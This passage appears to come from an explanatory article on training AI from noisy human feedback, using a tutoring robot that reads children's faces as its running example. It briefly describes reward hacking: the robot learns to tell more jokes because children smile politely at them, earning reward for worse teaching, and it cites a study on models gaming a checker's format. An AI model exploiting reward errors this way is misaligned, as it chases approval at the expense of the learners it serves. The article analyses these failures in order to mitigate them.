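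The type of error made a large difference. Mistakes about clips in which the robot used very different amounts of force were sometimes easier to filter than random ones, perhaps because they followed an obvious pattern. The most damaging mistakes usually involved clips for which the learner's predictions were uncertain. In one test of such mistakes, with 40 per cent errors, the running robot's score fell to almost zero, compared with 309 for random errors.

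Cai and colleagues report a more hopeful result. They made their checker reject 5 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others, but corrected the rewards as if the rate were the same for all. Average accuracy rose to 31 or 32 per cent, depending on the method, from 18 per cent without a correction. However, the checker accepted wrong answers at the same rate in every format, so the model could not earn extra rewards for bad work by changing its format, the way the robot can by telling more jokes.

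Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether errors only slow training or make it go wrong depends on their pattern, while the error rate determines how large the effect is. Egashira and colleagues likewise call for researchers to describe which outputs a checker misjudges, as well as how many.

### When to ask

Asking the child can correct a misread expression, and a well-chosen question can also reveal whether she was reacting to the robot at all. But questions interrupt the lesson, and people tire of answering them. A reasonable rule is to ask when

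chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the question

Suppose that a misread reward costs the child two minutes of good teaching later on, because the robot chooses a worse explanation, and that a question takes 15 seconds. The error rates for the two explanations then give these results:

| Reaction | Chance that the reading is wrong | Expected cost of not asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
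| Smile at the plain demonstration | 10% | 12 seconds | No |
| Frown at the plain demonstration | 37% | 44 seconds | Yes |
| Smile at the story | 23% | 27 seconds | Yes |
| Frown at the story | 20% | 24 seconds | Yes |

How the robot should allow for a possible misreading depends on how it uses the reaction. If a frown only makes it repeat the explanation once, a mistake might waste 30 seconds. Even with a 37 per cent chance of error, the expected delay is only 11 seconds, so the robot should just repeat the explanation.

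The rule also assumes that the child answers truthfully. If a share q of answers are wrong, a question reduces the chance of error only from p to q, so the robot should ask when (p − q) × the time lost to an error exceeds the time the question takes. A child who smiles out of politeness may also say she understood for the same reason. If 15 per cent of answers are wrong, asking about a smile at the story saves only about nine seconds and is no longer worthwhile. The robot could instead ask her to add a third and a quarter, which would take longer but which she couldn't answer correctly out of politeness alone.

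A robot that doesn't know its error rates may assume that smiles at the story are as reliable as smiles at the demonstration. It will then never ask about the smiles at the story, and so never discover its mistake. To avoid this, it should ask about a few reactions chosen at random, however confident it is. The answers would also supply the separate error rates that the surrogate reward needs.

Asking also worked for the robot arm that helped people build and pack things, because this kept false alarms from changing what the arm did.

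### When to withhold judgement

A robot can also assign no reward when its reading of a reaction is uncertain. This helps with errors caused by poor light, covered faces and ambiguous expressions, if the robot can detect which readings are unreliable.

Suppose that half of a child's reactions are clear and the robot misreads 10 per cent of them, while the other half are unclear and it misreads 40 per cent. A comparison that would take 100 perfectly read reactions takes about 400 if the robot gives them all equal weight. If the robot ignores the unclear reactions, the comparison takes about 310, including the ones ignored. Giving the unclear reactions a quarter of the weight of the clear ones reduces the number slightly more, to about 290.

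These gains depend on *calibration*, which means that the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated system assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of a large set of readings, about 80 per cent of them are correct. The confidence must be about what the child thought of the explanation, not just whether she smiled.

Discarded reactions, like missing ones, can bias the rewards if more of them are disapproval than approval. Asking about some of the discarded reactions would show whether this is happening.

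### Learning one person's habits

Some errors repeat because of how a particular person reacts. Consider a boy who frowns after 70 per cent of the explanations he dislikes, but also after 60 per cent of those he likes, because he frowns when concentrating. For him, e+ is 0.6 and e− is 0.3, so the multiplier is only 0.1. A robot given these error rates would almost ignore his frowns and ask him more often.

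Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, argue that robots need to interpret emotion differently for each user. Data from the individual also helped in the studies with neck cameras and the sorting robot. But measuring error rates for one person takes many answers. If the robot asked the boy about 20 explanations he liked, its estimate of his e+ would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. The robot would do better to start with the average for other children and move gradually towards his own figures.

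Calibrating the system to each person doesn't solve the problem with jokes. If a girl smiles out of politeness only at jokes, her average error rates won't show this, just as the class's average didn't.

### Adding evidence that does not come from faces

Exercise marks can correct errors that reading faces would not reveal. If children solve fewer problems after the story than after the demonstration, the marks are evidence against the story, however much the children smile. Ratings can also help, although a child may give a high rating to be polite.

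The system must also decide how much weight to give each source. DQN-TAMER reduced the weight on human feedback on a fixed schedule, which suits a task with a reliable reward of its own. For a tutor, it makes more sense to base the weights on how well each source has predicted later results, so that smiles count for less if they turn out to be poor predictors of learning. But marks don't show whether a child has come to hate fractions, so the robot shouldn't ignore her face entirely.

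Even a few independent checks may help. Gupta and Joshi found that occasional verification can rescue language models trained on rewards they generate themselves.

### Letting people see and correct the reading

A misreading is easier to correct if the person knows about it. The robot could say, "You looked unsure about that step, so I'll draw it." The child can then reply that she was looking at the boy with the noisy chair, and the robot can cancel the reward. This helps the robot find reactions it has credited to the wrong cause, which are hard to detect from the face alone. A teacher could also read a list of the robot's conclusions and notice that it has begun to favour jokes.

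Broekens and Chetouani propose a less direct method, in which the robot uses emotional expressions to show how its learning is going, based on the difference between the outcome it expected and the one it got. They cite an experiment in which people preferred an expressive robot that made a mistake and tried to correct it over a more efficient one that did not communicate. This suggests that people may accept expressive robots, but if the robot learns from faces, people may smile at its expression of disappointment and so reward the mistake.

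The robot also cannot assume that a child who says nothing agrees with its reading. In Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, people were silent about 30 per cent of the time. When the researchers told people that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, agents trained on their feedback averaged 447 points, compared with 462 under open-ended instructions. When the researchers told people that silence would mean the agent could have done better, the average was 459. The wording of "Tell me if I've got that wrong" may therefore affect how much the robot learns from the answers.
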